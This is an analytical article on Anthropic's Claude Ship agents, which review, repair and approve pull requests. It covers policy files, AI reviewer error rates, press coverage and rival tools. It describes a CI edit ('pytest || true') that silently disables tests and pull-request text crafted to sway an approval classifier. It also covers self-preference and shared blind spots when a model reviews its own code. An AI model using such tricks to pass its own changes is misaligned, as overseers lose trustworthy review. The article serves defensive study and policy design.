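Claude Approvals always requires a person to approve changes to certain files, regardless of the policy. Mawer's second criticism is that the list of these files is too short.

| File | What it controls | On the protected list? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy files and `.claude/classifiers/` | Who must approve later changes | Yes |
| `REVIEW.md` in the repository's top folder | What Code Review looks for | Yes |
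| `CODEOWNERS` | Whose review GitHub can require | Yes |
| `.gitattributes` | How Git handles and compares files | Yes |
| `.gitmodules`, submodule pointers and symlinks | Links to other repositories or files | Yes |
| `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` | How coding agents work on the project | No |
| `.mcp.json` | Which outside tools and data Claude Code can connect to | No |
| Workflows and other settings in `.github/` | CI, among other things | No |

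Anthropic's policy reference, which Mawer quotes, is blunt about the rest: "Don't rely on other files being protected."

The list mostly covers files that affect how Claude and GitHub judge a change. It leaves out the instructions for the agents that write the code and the CI workflows that test it. Anthropic is more cautious with `/ship`, which won't commit edits to `CLAUDE.md` or anything in `.github/`, according to Osmani. If a developer commits the same edits herself, the starter policy may let Claude approve them.

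A tiny change to a CI workflow can do a lot of damage:

```diff
-      - run: pytest
+      - run: pytest || true
```

`pytest` runs the shop's Python tests. With `|| true` added, this step succeeds even when the tests fail. CI is still a required check and still passes, but it no longer protects the invoice code. Code Review might well flag this edit. It would have less reason to flag a new instruction to agents in `CLAUDE.md` that small billing changes don't need tests, although that instruction could weaken many later pull requests.

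The shop can protect these files with one more rule:

```yaml
  - purpose: "These files steer agents and checks, so two people sign off."
    paths:
      - "**/CLAUDE.md"
      - "**/AGENTS.md"
      - "**/REVIEW.md"
      - "**/.mcp.json"
      - ".claude/**"
      - ".github/**"
      - "pyproject.toml"
      - "requirements.txt"
      - "pytest.ini"
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
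    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

The last three files contain the shop's dependencies and test settings. Another project would list different files here, such as `package.json`. The rule also covers `REVIEW.md` files in subfolders, which the built-in list leaves out.

The rule should also cover files on the protected list. As ryanvale notes, the person the check waits for in observe mode can be the author. If that is still true once the policy is enforced, the built-in protection stops a bot, but not a developer, from changing the policy alone. The shop should also give these files code owners, so that GitHub requires another person's review even if someone breaks the policy or turns it off.

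### When an author's text sways a classifier

A classifier may read text that the pull request's author wrote. Mawer quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that this text can influence the classifier's answer and lower the requirements the pull request must meet. The documented remedy is to require a person for changes to important paths "in a rule that reads no classifier".

The shop's billing rule already works this way. It requires two people because of where the files are, regardless of how a classifier labels the change. Only a rule with `override` could remove the requirement for a second person.

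Mawer would go further and never let a classifier remove a reviewer on any path. Anthropic suggests that test fixtures could need only one reviewer once Code Review passes, and a policy treats Code Review's result as a classifier's answer. If the fixtures would otherwise need two reviewers, Mawer's rule forbids dropping one, while Anthropic's advice allows it as long as the fixtures aren't important.

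Anthropic's version seems reasonable for the shop's sample data, where a wrong answer would at worst make a test less useful. A team that hasn't sorted its folders by risk should follow Mawer's rule, because it doesn't yet know which paths need protection.

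## What is known about letting an AI approve AI-written code

A careful policy limits which changes Claude can approve but doesn't make Claude better at spotting bad ones. Claude Approvals is two weeks old, and there seems to be no published study of how often it approves changes it shouldn't. The available evidence comes from Anthropic's own teams, a few companies, one developer's logs and research on related tasks.

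### Anthropic's warning and who answers for a merged change

In the launch announcement, Anthropic warns that "Claude Ship uses AI and may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues." The warning is in the first image's text description, where many readers won't look.

The warning covers all three agents, including the one that approves changes. A team that lets Claude approve changes should expect some faulty ones to merge, and decide beforehand who will fix them. If the online shop sends out wrong invoices, its customers will complain to the shop, whatever the terms of its contract with Anthropic.

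Within a team, people are usually responsible for code submitted under their names. GitHub tells developers who use its Copilot assistant that they are responsible for any code they commit, including understanding what it does. The Claude Code team's rule is that whoever merges a change owns it. Under both rules, the developer is responsible for the invoice fix. Claude's approval doesn't reduce her responsibility, but it can mean that no colleague shares it.

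### How the Claude Code team checks its own changes

The most detailed evidence comes from the Claude Code team, which relies on much more than an AI reviewer. Wang describes these layers:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the first one's work |
| On the pull request | CI, a bug review by Claude and a separate security review all run, and a failure or an open finding blocks the merge |
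| Approval | A classifier decides whether the change needs no person, one or two |
| Merge | The merge queue repeats the checks on the latest code |
| Release | Employees use the change first, and it then reaches customers gradually |
| Afterwards | The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble, and can switch a feature off or revert the change |

The team keeps many new features behind flags, which can turn a feature off without a new release. Wang says the team invested heavily in making mistakes quick and easy to undo.

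People still have to approve the riskiest changes. According to paddo, these include changes to billing, the CI files and the updater that installs new versions on users' machines. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Willison reports that the team reviews critical changes by hand and relies more on automated review for the product's "outer layers".

According to paddo, the team also turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the score. After one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review, the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink the change.

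Claude Ship provides only the AI review and the approval rules in this process. The customer has to supply the tests, the flags, the gradual release and a way to undo mistakes. This matters most for the shop's billing code, where reverting a change doesn't recall invoices already sent.

### Why the team's revert figures prove less than they seem to

From June to September 2026, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it later had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. If the team had been letting in many more obvious mistakes, that share would probably have risen.

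A smaller share can still mean more reverts in total, though, and users notice how many things break. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 5 percent, or 50, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3 percent, or 60. These numbers are invented, but they match a doubling in merged pull requests and a 40 percent fall in the share reverted.

It's also hard to tell what caused the fall, because the team had no control group and changed several things at once. Anthropic released new models during those months, so Claude may have written better code. Agents may also have split the work into smaller pull requests, each less likely to contain a fault.

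Not every fault leads to a revert, because the team can switch off a flag or push a correction instead. Some faults also stay hidden for months, and the September changes had had much less time to cause trouble than the June ones when Wang's account came out on 15 October.

For a team considering Claude Approvals, the main problem with the figures is that they combine changes no person approved with changes two people approved. A better test would take the changes the classifier marks as needing no human review, send a random half to a human reviewer anyway, and compare how many faults turn up later in each half. Anthropic merges more than enough changes to run this test.

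### What customers and other companies report

Anthropic's product page quotes two customers. Vatsal Bhatt, a director of engineering at the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, says Code Review has often caught real problems before a human reviewer reached the pull request, and that PR Steward then helped the contributor fix them. Alex Devkar of Carvana says PR Steward is saving time on review feedback for teams in its pilot.

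Anthropic chose these statements to sell the product, and neither includes a number. They're still useful evidence that the first two agents can help at large companies, but they provide very little support for letting Claude approve pull requests. Bhatt mentions Claude Approvals only as one of the agents that start automatically, and adds that TELUS keeps a human in the loop. Devkar doesn't mention Claude Approvals.

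*Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic that also involved a human reviewer. A customer had misunderstood a page about which usage data an administrator's key could retrieve. A product manager asked Claude whether anyone was fixing the page, and Claude opened a pull request. Code Review found nothing that should block the change, a human documentation reviewer signed off, and the correction passed Claude Approvals and merged that evening. The example shows that the process can be quick for a small correction, even with a human reviewer.

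Intercom, which makes customer service software, seems to have gone further. According to ZURB, a design company, pull requests that an AI approves at Intercom ship five times faster than those that people approve, and the company reverts fewer of them. But ZURB also presents Intercom as an example of letting a risk score decide who reviews a change. If the AI gets the safest changes, such as typo fixes, its approvals should lead to fewer reverts even if it reviews no better than a person.

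### How many faults AI reviewers find

Anthropic has published something close to a false-alarm rate for Code Review, but apparently not the share of real faults it finds.

When Anthropic released Code Review in March 2026, it reported that its engineers marked less than 1 percent of findings as incorrect. The true share of incorrect findings is probably higher, since a busy engineer may ignore one without marking it. Code Review found problems in 84 percent of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, and averaged 7.5 problems per pull request of that size. For pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines, the figures were 31 percent and 0.5. These figures don't measure how many faults the reviewer missed.

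Anthropic has described one serious miss in detail, a bug in Claude Code that it fixed in April 2026. The bug got past several human and automated reviews, two kinds of tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in stale sessions, and the company needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

Anthropic then reran Code Review on the pull requests responsible. With access to all the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 didn't. The test suggests that both the model and the code it can see make a difference, though one bug can't establish a detection rate, and Anthropic already knew where to look. If the shop keeps its price calculations in a separate repository, Claude may miss a mismatch that a colleague who knows both repositories would notice.

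The developer paddo's logs give a rough idea of what Claude misses when it reviews code. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, paddo used OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini for a second review after Claude's own. Of the 51 second reviews, 29 found a serious bug, and 45 found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real when it checked. The bugs included a refund that the software counted twice after a payment timed out, and a file path that let one user read another's files.

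These figures make Claude look worse than they should. The 51 reviews often covered the same code, and the 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found serious bugs. Some commits arrived between the two reviews, so Claude couldn't have caught the bugs in them. The reviews also ran at medium effort. Because paddo didn't count the serious bugs that Claude found first, there is no way to calculate a detection rate from the logs. They do show that a clean review by Claude doesn't establish that a payment change is safe.

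### Whether the writer and the reviewer share blind spots

If Claude misunderstands something when it writes a change, it may misunderstand it again when it reviews the change. The agents that check Code Review's findings don't remove this risk, because they are Claude too. Paddo argues that their votes aren't independent, because five copies of a model share its blind spots.

Tests that paddo ran on coding tasks support this. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one task in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol repeatedly left out the same instruction to users, but Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. On another task, every company's model failed. The models were writing code in these tests, so the results don't directly measure how well they review it.

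Research on other tasks supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard's questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies, so having another company's model review the code is only a partial solution.

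A model may also rate its own work too highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 as judges of news summaries and found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. These models are now old, and the quality of a summary is partly a matter of taste. An AI reviewer that runs the code has less room for favouritism, because it can check facts such as whether an invoice issued on 31 January crashes the program.

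The best response to shared blind spots is to add a reviewer likely to have different ones, such as a colleague or a model from another company. In paddo's process, Claude checks the second model's findings and rejects about one in four as wrong. This saves the developer from chasing false alarms, but it could also bring the blind spot back, because Claude may reject a correct finding about something it doesn't understand. For code that handles money, a person should look at any serious finding that Claude rejects.

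### How many faults get through

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much shared blind spots could matter. Suppose agents write 1,000 changes for the shop, and 100 of these each contain one serious fault that CI doesn't catch. Suppose also that the shop has tested Claude on old faults that people wrote, and it found 80 percent of them.

If Claude is no more likely to miss its own faults than other people's, it misses 20 percent of the 100 faults, so 20 get through.

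Now suppose that half of the faults come from misunderstandings that Claude has both when it writes and when it reviews. It might, for example, misread the shop's payment terms in the same way each time. Assume that Claude catches only 20 percent of these faults, but still catches 80 percent of the others:

- Of the 50 faults from shared misunderstandings, 50 × 0.8 = 40 get through.
- Of the other 50, 50 × 0.2 = 10 get through.

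That makes 50 faults instead of 20, although the reviewer did just as well in the shop's test.

The next table adds a second reviewer. A second review by Claude is as likely as the first to find each kind of fault. The other company's model finds 80 percent of all faults and the colleague finds 60 percent, and neither shares Claude's misunderstandings.

| Who reviews the changes | Faults left if misses are independent | Faults left with shared blind spots |
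|---|---|---|
| Claude once | 20 | 50 |
| Claude twice | 4 | 34 |
| Claude and another company's model | 4 | 10 |
| Claude and a colleague | 8 | 20 |

A second review by Claude is better than a colleague's if its misses are independent of the first review's, because Claude finds more faults. If the two Claude reviews tend to miss the same faults, a colleague's review is more useful, even if the colleague overlooks 40 percent of faults.

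The third row is optimistic, because accurate models often make the same mistakes. If the other company's model found only half of the faults caused by Claude's misunderstandings, 22 faults would get through instead of 10. That is slightly worse than using the colleague, but still better than using Claude twice.

Nobody knows the real numbers for Claude Ship, but a team can improve its own estimate by including agent-written faults when it tests Code Review on old pull requests, and counting them separately. If Claude finds a much smaller share of those faults than of the ones people wrote, the team has a good reason to add a different reviewer before it lets Claude approve code.

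### How carefully people approve things

The case for AI approval depends partly on how good human approvals are. A tired reviewer who approves code without reading it catches no problems and delays the change.

The best numbers come from a related task, deciding whether Claude may run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why a classifier now makes most of these decisions instead of the developer. Developers had been approving 97 percent of the requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that developers weren't paying attention.

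Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's results stayed the same.

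In this test, the automated classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the human testers stopped only 6 of them.

Code review differs from approving commands, because a request to run a command interrupts other work and people can dismiss it in a second, while a colleague who reviews a pull request has usually set aside time to read it. Anthropic's own data suggest that people take larger decisions more seriously, since developers reject 39 percent of the plans Claude asks them to approve. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own, and Anthropic sells the classifier that did better.

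The experiment is good evidence that people stop paying attention when they have to approve many small things. It doesn't show that a colleague would read the shop's new billing calculation carelessly. If anything, it supports sending people fewer changes, and only those that deserve a close look.

In busy teams, the alternative to AI approval may be no review at all. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data that Faros AI published in March 2026 on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3 percent. Osmani attributes this to reviewers being unable to keep up, rather than to any decision to stop reviewing.

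In the same data, incidents per pull request more than tripled, which is a reason for caution about merging changes faster. Faros AI observed these teams rather than running an experiment, so other differences between them may explain part of the increase. Still, not every team gets the Claude Code team's falling share of reverts when agents write more of its code. The Claude Code team has several layers of checks and knows the model unusually well, and other teams may have neither advantage.

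Letting Claude handle routine approvals makes code safer only if people spend the time saved on riskier changes. Bhatt says this happens at TELUS. A manager can check whether reviews of sensitive code become longer and find more faults after Claude takes over the easy ones. Even if they don't, the time saved may be worth having.

### What a team stops learning

Even an AI reviewer that found every fault wouldn't help colleagues understand each other's code.

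In Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer whose team now needs only an AI tool's approval to merge regrets losing some of the benefits of reviews. Reviews had helped the developer learn about unfamiliar parts of the system, pick up new ways of writing code and practise explaining technical preferences. This is one person's experience, but revert rates can't measure this kind of loss. The shop might notice it a year later, when the only person who understands the invoice code leaves.

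The usual reply is that nobody understands all of a large codebase anyway. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says none of its members keeps a complete mental model of the code. That seems reasonable as long as someone understands each important part. People also learn little from changes they only skim, so a team doesn't lose much when it stops skimming them.

A team can replace some of the lost learning. The shop could have two developers go through the week's most interesting merged changes together. This would take less time than reviewing everything, and nobody would be waiting for the result. But someone has to schedule these sessions, whereas required reviews happen even when people don't feel like doing them.

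People may also learn less from the reviews they still do. ZURB describes what Jake Albaugh calls "cognitive surrender", in which someone adopts a model's view because the output looks polished. A reviewer who starts with Claude's findings may check little beyond those lines. On important changes, reviewers can avoid this by reading the code before the findings.

### Accountability and rules that require a second person

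When one developer writes, repairs and merges a change, that developer answers for it. But when a bot opens a pull request, PR Steward repairs it, Claude approves it and GitHub merges it automatically, no person has committed or merged anything, so neither GitHub's principle nor the Claude Code team's rule identifies who is responsible. The simplest solution is to name a person for each bot before letting its changes merge without human review. That person doesn't have to read every change, but is contacted if one breaks something.

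Naming someone after the fact isn't enough for companies that must practise separation of duties, which means that nobody can both make a change and put it into use alone. The rule guards against honest mistakes, but also against a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password. Claude is a weaker defence against a dishonest author than against a careless one, because a dishonest author could word a pull request to sway an AI reviewer, as with a classifier, and try several versions without making a colleague suspicious.

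PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle card payments, accepts automated code reviews. But if a company relies on manual reviews, someone other than the author has to do them, and management has to approve the result before release. The standard also requires documented approval from authorised parties for changes to live systems. The company's assessor would decide whether Claude could be one of those parties, and may well decide that it can't.

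Claude Approvals leaves a written reason for each decision, which can help with record-keeping. But where GitHub counts Claude's approval, an auditor who picks a merged change at random could find that only an app approved it.

The shop's policy already requires two people for billing and checkout. For an audit, the shop should extend the payments team's required review to any other code that handles card payments, so that GitHub records a second person's approval. Claude can still approve corrections to the documentation, which auditors are much less likely to care about.

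## How the press and developers received the launch

Most articles about Claude Ship came out within a day of the launch, before anyone outside Anthropic and its pilot customers could have used it for long. Mawer tried a starter policy on a real repository, but the other articles mostly show what Anthropic announced and how people reacted to the idea.

### Coverage that repeats the announcement

Pogorelec wrote one of the fullest news accounts, for the security site Help Net Security. It follows Anthropic's announcement closely. Pogorelec notes that administrators can set a monthly spending limit for PR Steward as well as for Code Review. Anthropic was still rolling out `/ship` on 24 November, according to the article, so some developers who read about the command that day may not have had it yet.

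Reuters covered the launch in a short list of facts, which Deccan Chronicle and other outlets reprinted. TechRepublic followed on 26 November with an explainer on how the agents work, what they cost and where teams still need human reviewers.

Park (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Ship Lets AI Review and Approve Code Changes*, summarised three other outlets' coverage for the website Explosion. According to Park, TechCrunch presented Claude Ship as an answer to the backlog of AI-generated code and stressed that the agents handle routine approvals. 9to5Mac described it as a feature for people who write and ship software, while XDA Developers noted that it can resolve merge conflicts.

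Park relied on these articles and wrote that it was unclear who could use Claude Ship and how teams would limit Claude's approvals, although Anthropic's announcement covers both. He also listed Anthropic as a private company, although it had gone public less than a week earlier.

Claude Approvals has no fixed definition of a "routine" change. Apart from a short list of protected files, a team can let Claude approve changes to anything, including billing code.

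### Coverage that adds a judgement

The headline of Kobie's (2026) ITPro article, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, quoted Anthropic's warning about missed bugs. Readers were much more likely to see the warning there than in the announcement.

At DevOps.com, Smith focused on the queue for reviews and wrote that Anthropic wants to "move that constraint". "Move" is a better description than "remove", because a team that no longer waits for reviewers may then wait for CI or for the people who repair faulty releases.

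In *Anthropic's Claude Ship automates the final stage of the software development pipeline*, published on the technology site SiliconANGLE, Wheatley (2026) considered approval the most interesting of the three functions, because AI tools could already review and fix code. He also quoted Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, who thinks Claude needs to expand into writing requirements before the code is written and handling testing, documentation and releases afterward.

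Mueller called this "a huge challenge" because companies release software in so many different ways, and he expects early adopters to find out what works. He was judging Anthropic's strategy more than the product. Claude Ship works only with GitHub and stops at approval, so it avoids most of the variety Mueller describes. Because it stops at approval, it also doesn't automate the final stage of development, despite Wheatley's title.

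### Claims that are wrong or depend on the settings

#### Claude ships or merges code by itself

TechRadar's *Good news for AI coders* (Hale, 2026) has one of the boldest headlines, in which Claude Ship can "ship code fixes all on its own". Developers usually use "ship" to mean releasing software to its users. PR Steward only pushes fixes to the pull request's branch. For one of those fixes to reach customers without anyone stepping in, all of these would have to be true:

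1. PR Steward starts automatically.
2. The team enforces a policy that lets Claude approve the change without another person.
3. GitHub's rules don't require anyone else's approval.
4. Auto-merge is on for the pull request.
5. The company automatically releases whatever reaches its main branch.

Even then, GitHub merges the pull request. A team that follows Anthropic's advice starts with PR Steward in Manual mode and Claude Approvals in observe mode, so the first two conditions aren't met.

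Some of the confusion may arise because Claude can merge pull requests elsewhere. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes an auto-merge option in the desktop app, which has Claude try to merge a developer's pull requests if she turns it on. With `/ship`, according to Pogorelec, merging depends on the developer's own permissions and the repository's branch rules.

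Deccan Chronicle made the opposite mistake. Its summary describes "the tool" as designed not to approve or merge changes on its own, but in the Reuters text that sentence refers to PR Steward. The description is wrong for Claude Ship, which includes an agent for approving changes.

#### No human is involved

Wheatley wrote that developers can hand final approval to Claude, so they only have to set quality and security standards. This is possible only for changes that the policy lets Claude approve. The clearest case with no human involved is a bot's pull request under a rule with `seats: 0`.

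#### The agents work in sequence

Wheatley writes that Claude Approvals takes over once PR Steward is done. *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship* (Faisal, 2026) similarly describes three agents that pass a pull request from one to the next. Anthropic's announcement gives the same impression, but Claude can approve a change before Code Review has finished, unless the policy makes it wait. A team that expects the agents to take turns may leave that condition out of its policy, and Claude could then approve a change that is still under review.

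#### AI approval is new

Wheatley wrote that automatic approval "has not been seen before" and that humans had always done the final review. Both claims are wrong, because GitHub had let Copilot approve pull requests since September, and ZURB had written in August about an AI approving pull requests at Intercom.

#### The launch date

Anthropic launched Claude Ship on Monday, 23 November 2026. Many articles are dated 24 November, either because they came out that day or because of time zones. Wheatley's article went up at 8:30 p.m. in New York, when it was already 24 November in London.

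### What developers said

Very few comments from developers are available. GYIBB, a site that turns online comments into product scores, based its *Claude Ship Review (2026)* on 17 comments from the first day or so. Fourteen came from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and one each came from Lemmy, Product Hunt and YouTube.

GYIBB gives Claude Ship 3.3 out of 10 and labels the score low-confidence. The score is based on too few comments to be a meaningful measurement, since the 12 percent classed as positive are two comments and the 35 percent classed as negative are six. The comment with the most votes, from Lemmy, is a general complaint about AI-driven development, that teams ship faster at first and the real problems appear "three months later".

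GYIBB also says that Claude Ship merges pull requests, and mentions a video whose title claims that it reviewed 100,000 of them in its first week. GYIBB rightly treats the number as unverified. But it last updated its page on 24 November, one day after Claude Ship launched, so the video couldn't have been reporting a full week of reviews.

The comments are more useful for their arguments than for their number.

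#### Whether a team could build it

One Hacker News commenter wrote that a bot that checks review comments and pushes fixes is "trivial for any engineering team", and asked who Claude Ship was for. Another found that Claude Ship matched a process they had already built, in which an agent called a "PR shepherd" did PR Steward's job. The second commenter took the resemblance as a good sign, but it also supports the first commenter's point.

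A team that wants to build its own review agent can start from Anthropic's GitHub Action for Claude Code. When Anthropic released Code Review, it said the action would remain open source and described it as less thorough and cheaper than the new product.

The basic loop of reading a failure, editing the code and pushing the result is probably easy to build. It takes more work to make the bot ignore instructions from strangers, keep secrets out of commits and stop when it keeps changing the same lines. An approver is harder still, because its rules have to be protected from the people whose changes it judges. Building only a repair bot and leaving approval to people would avoid the hardest part.

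The commenter who called the bot trivial also thought an agent should do this work before opening a pull request. `/code-review` already allows that for bugs Claude can find by reading the code. But colleagues usually comment after the pull request opens, and merge conflicts can appear until it merges.

#### Whether another company's model should do the review

Another commenter planned to propose Claude Ship at work because their team writes code with OpenAI's models and could have Claude review it. The commenter who had built a similar process rated Claude highly but thought open models, which anyone can download and run, "earn their keep as reviewers".

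These comments suggest that Code Review may be most useful to teams that don't write their code with Claude, because it is less likely to miss the same mistakes as the writer.

PR Steward could weaken that advantage, because if it repairs a change that an OpenAI model wrote, Claude then reviews code it partly wrote. A team that wants to keep writing and reviewing separate could use only Code Review and have the original model make the repairs.

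A review tool bought from another company may also use Claude. CodeRabbit sells a well-known AI review tool, and Anthropic's *Code review platform* lists it as a customer whose review system uses Claude. A team that writes code with Claude should ask which model a review tool uses before paying for a second opinion.

#### Whether Claude should approve at all

Several commenters joked about how much of the work Claude now does. One listed the stages from "Claude writes the code" to "Claude merges the code" and labelled the last "You are here, already, somehow??" Claude Ship does not merge code, but the worry behind the joke, that people are losing oversight of their code, also applies to approval.

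The more practical comments were cautious but not opposed. The commenter with the home-made process was beginning to favor letting AI merge only simple changes. A YouTube commenter advised running the policy in observe mode first and asked which changes, if any, a policy should approve without a person involved.

Developers had raised a more basic objection when Anthropic released Code Review in March. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, quoted a Hacker News commenter who asked why the AI hadn't written correct code in the first place. People also make mistakes that a second reading catches. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic's business model was to deliver buggy code "and then charge me to fix it". That concern is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic sells both the code-writing and reviewing tools, and a review costs more when Claude has more suspected faults to check.

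### Comparable tools

Other companies sell agents that look after pull requests. *Bitrig Can Now Track Your Pull Requests* (Macomber, 2026) announced one five days before Claude Ship launched, for Bitrig, a coding tool that works with projects for Apple devices. The agent fixes failing checks, responds to reviewers' requests and updates branches that have fallen behind, when the developer clicks a button or on a schedule. Bitrig can also follow every pull request its agents open. Macomber presents it as a way to get pull requests ready for the developer to merge.

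The table compares the features that the makers describe. "Not described" doesn't mean that a tool can't do something.

| Tool | Reviews | Repairs | Approves | Merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Ship | Yes | Yes, in beta | If the team's policy allows it, in beta | No, but GitHub's auto-merge can |
| Claude Code desktop app | Yes, before the code leaves the developer's machine | Failing checks, if the developer turns on auto-fix | Not described | If the developer turns on auto-merge |
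| GitHub Copilot code review | Yes | Suggests edits | If an administrator allows it | No, but GitHub's auto-merge can |
| Bitrig | Not described | Yes | Not described | Left to the developer |

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a "Watch and fix" mode that appears to do a similar job to PR Steward. It is unclear whether this mode can also approve or merge pull requests, so a team should check before giving it access to a repository.

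Teams can choose from several repair tools, and the best may be whichever works with the agent their developers already use. They have fewer options for approval. Copilot is the closest rival to Claude Approvals in the table, and the choice between them depends mostly on whether a team wants different rules for different folders enough to write and maintain a policy.
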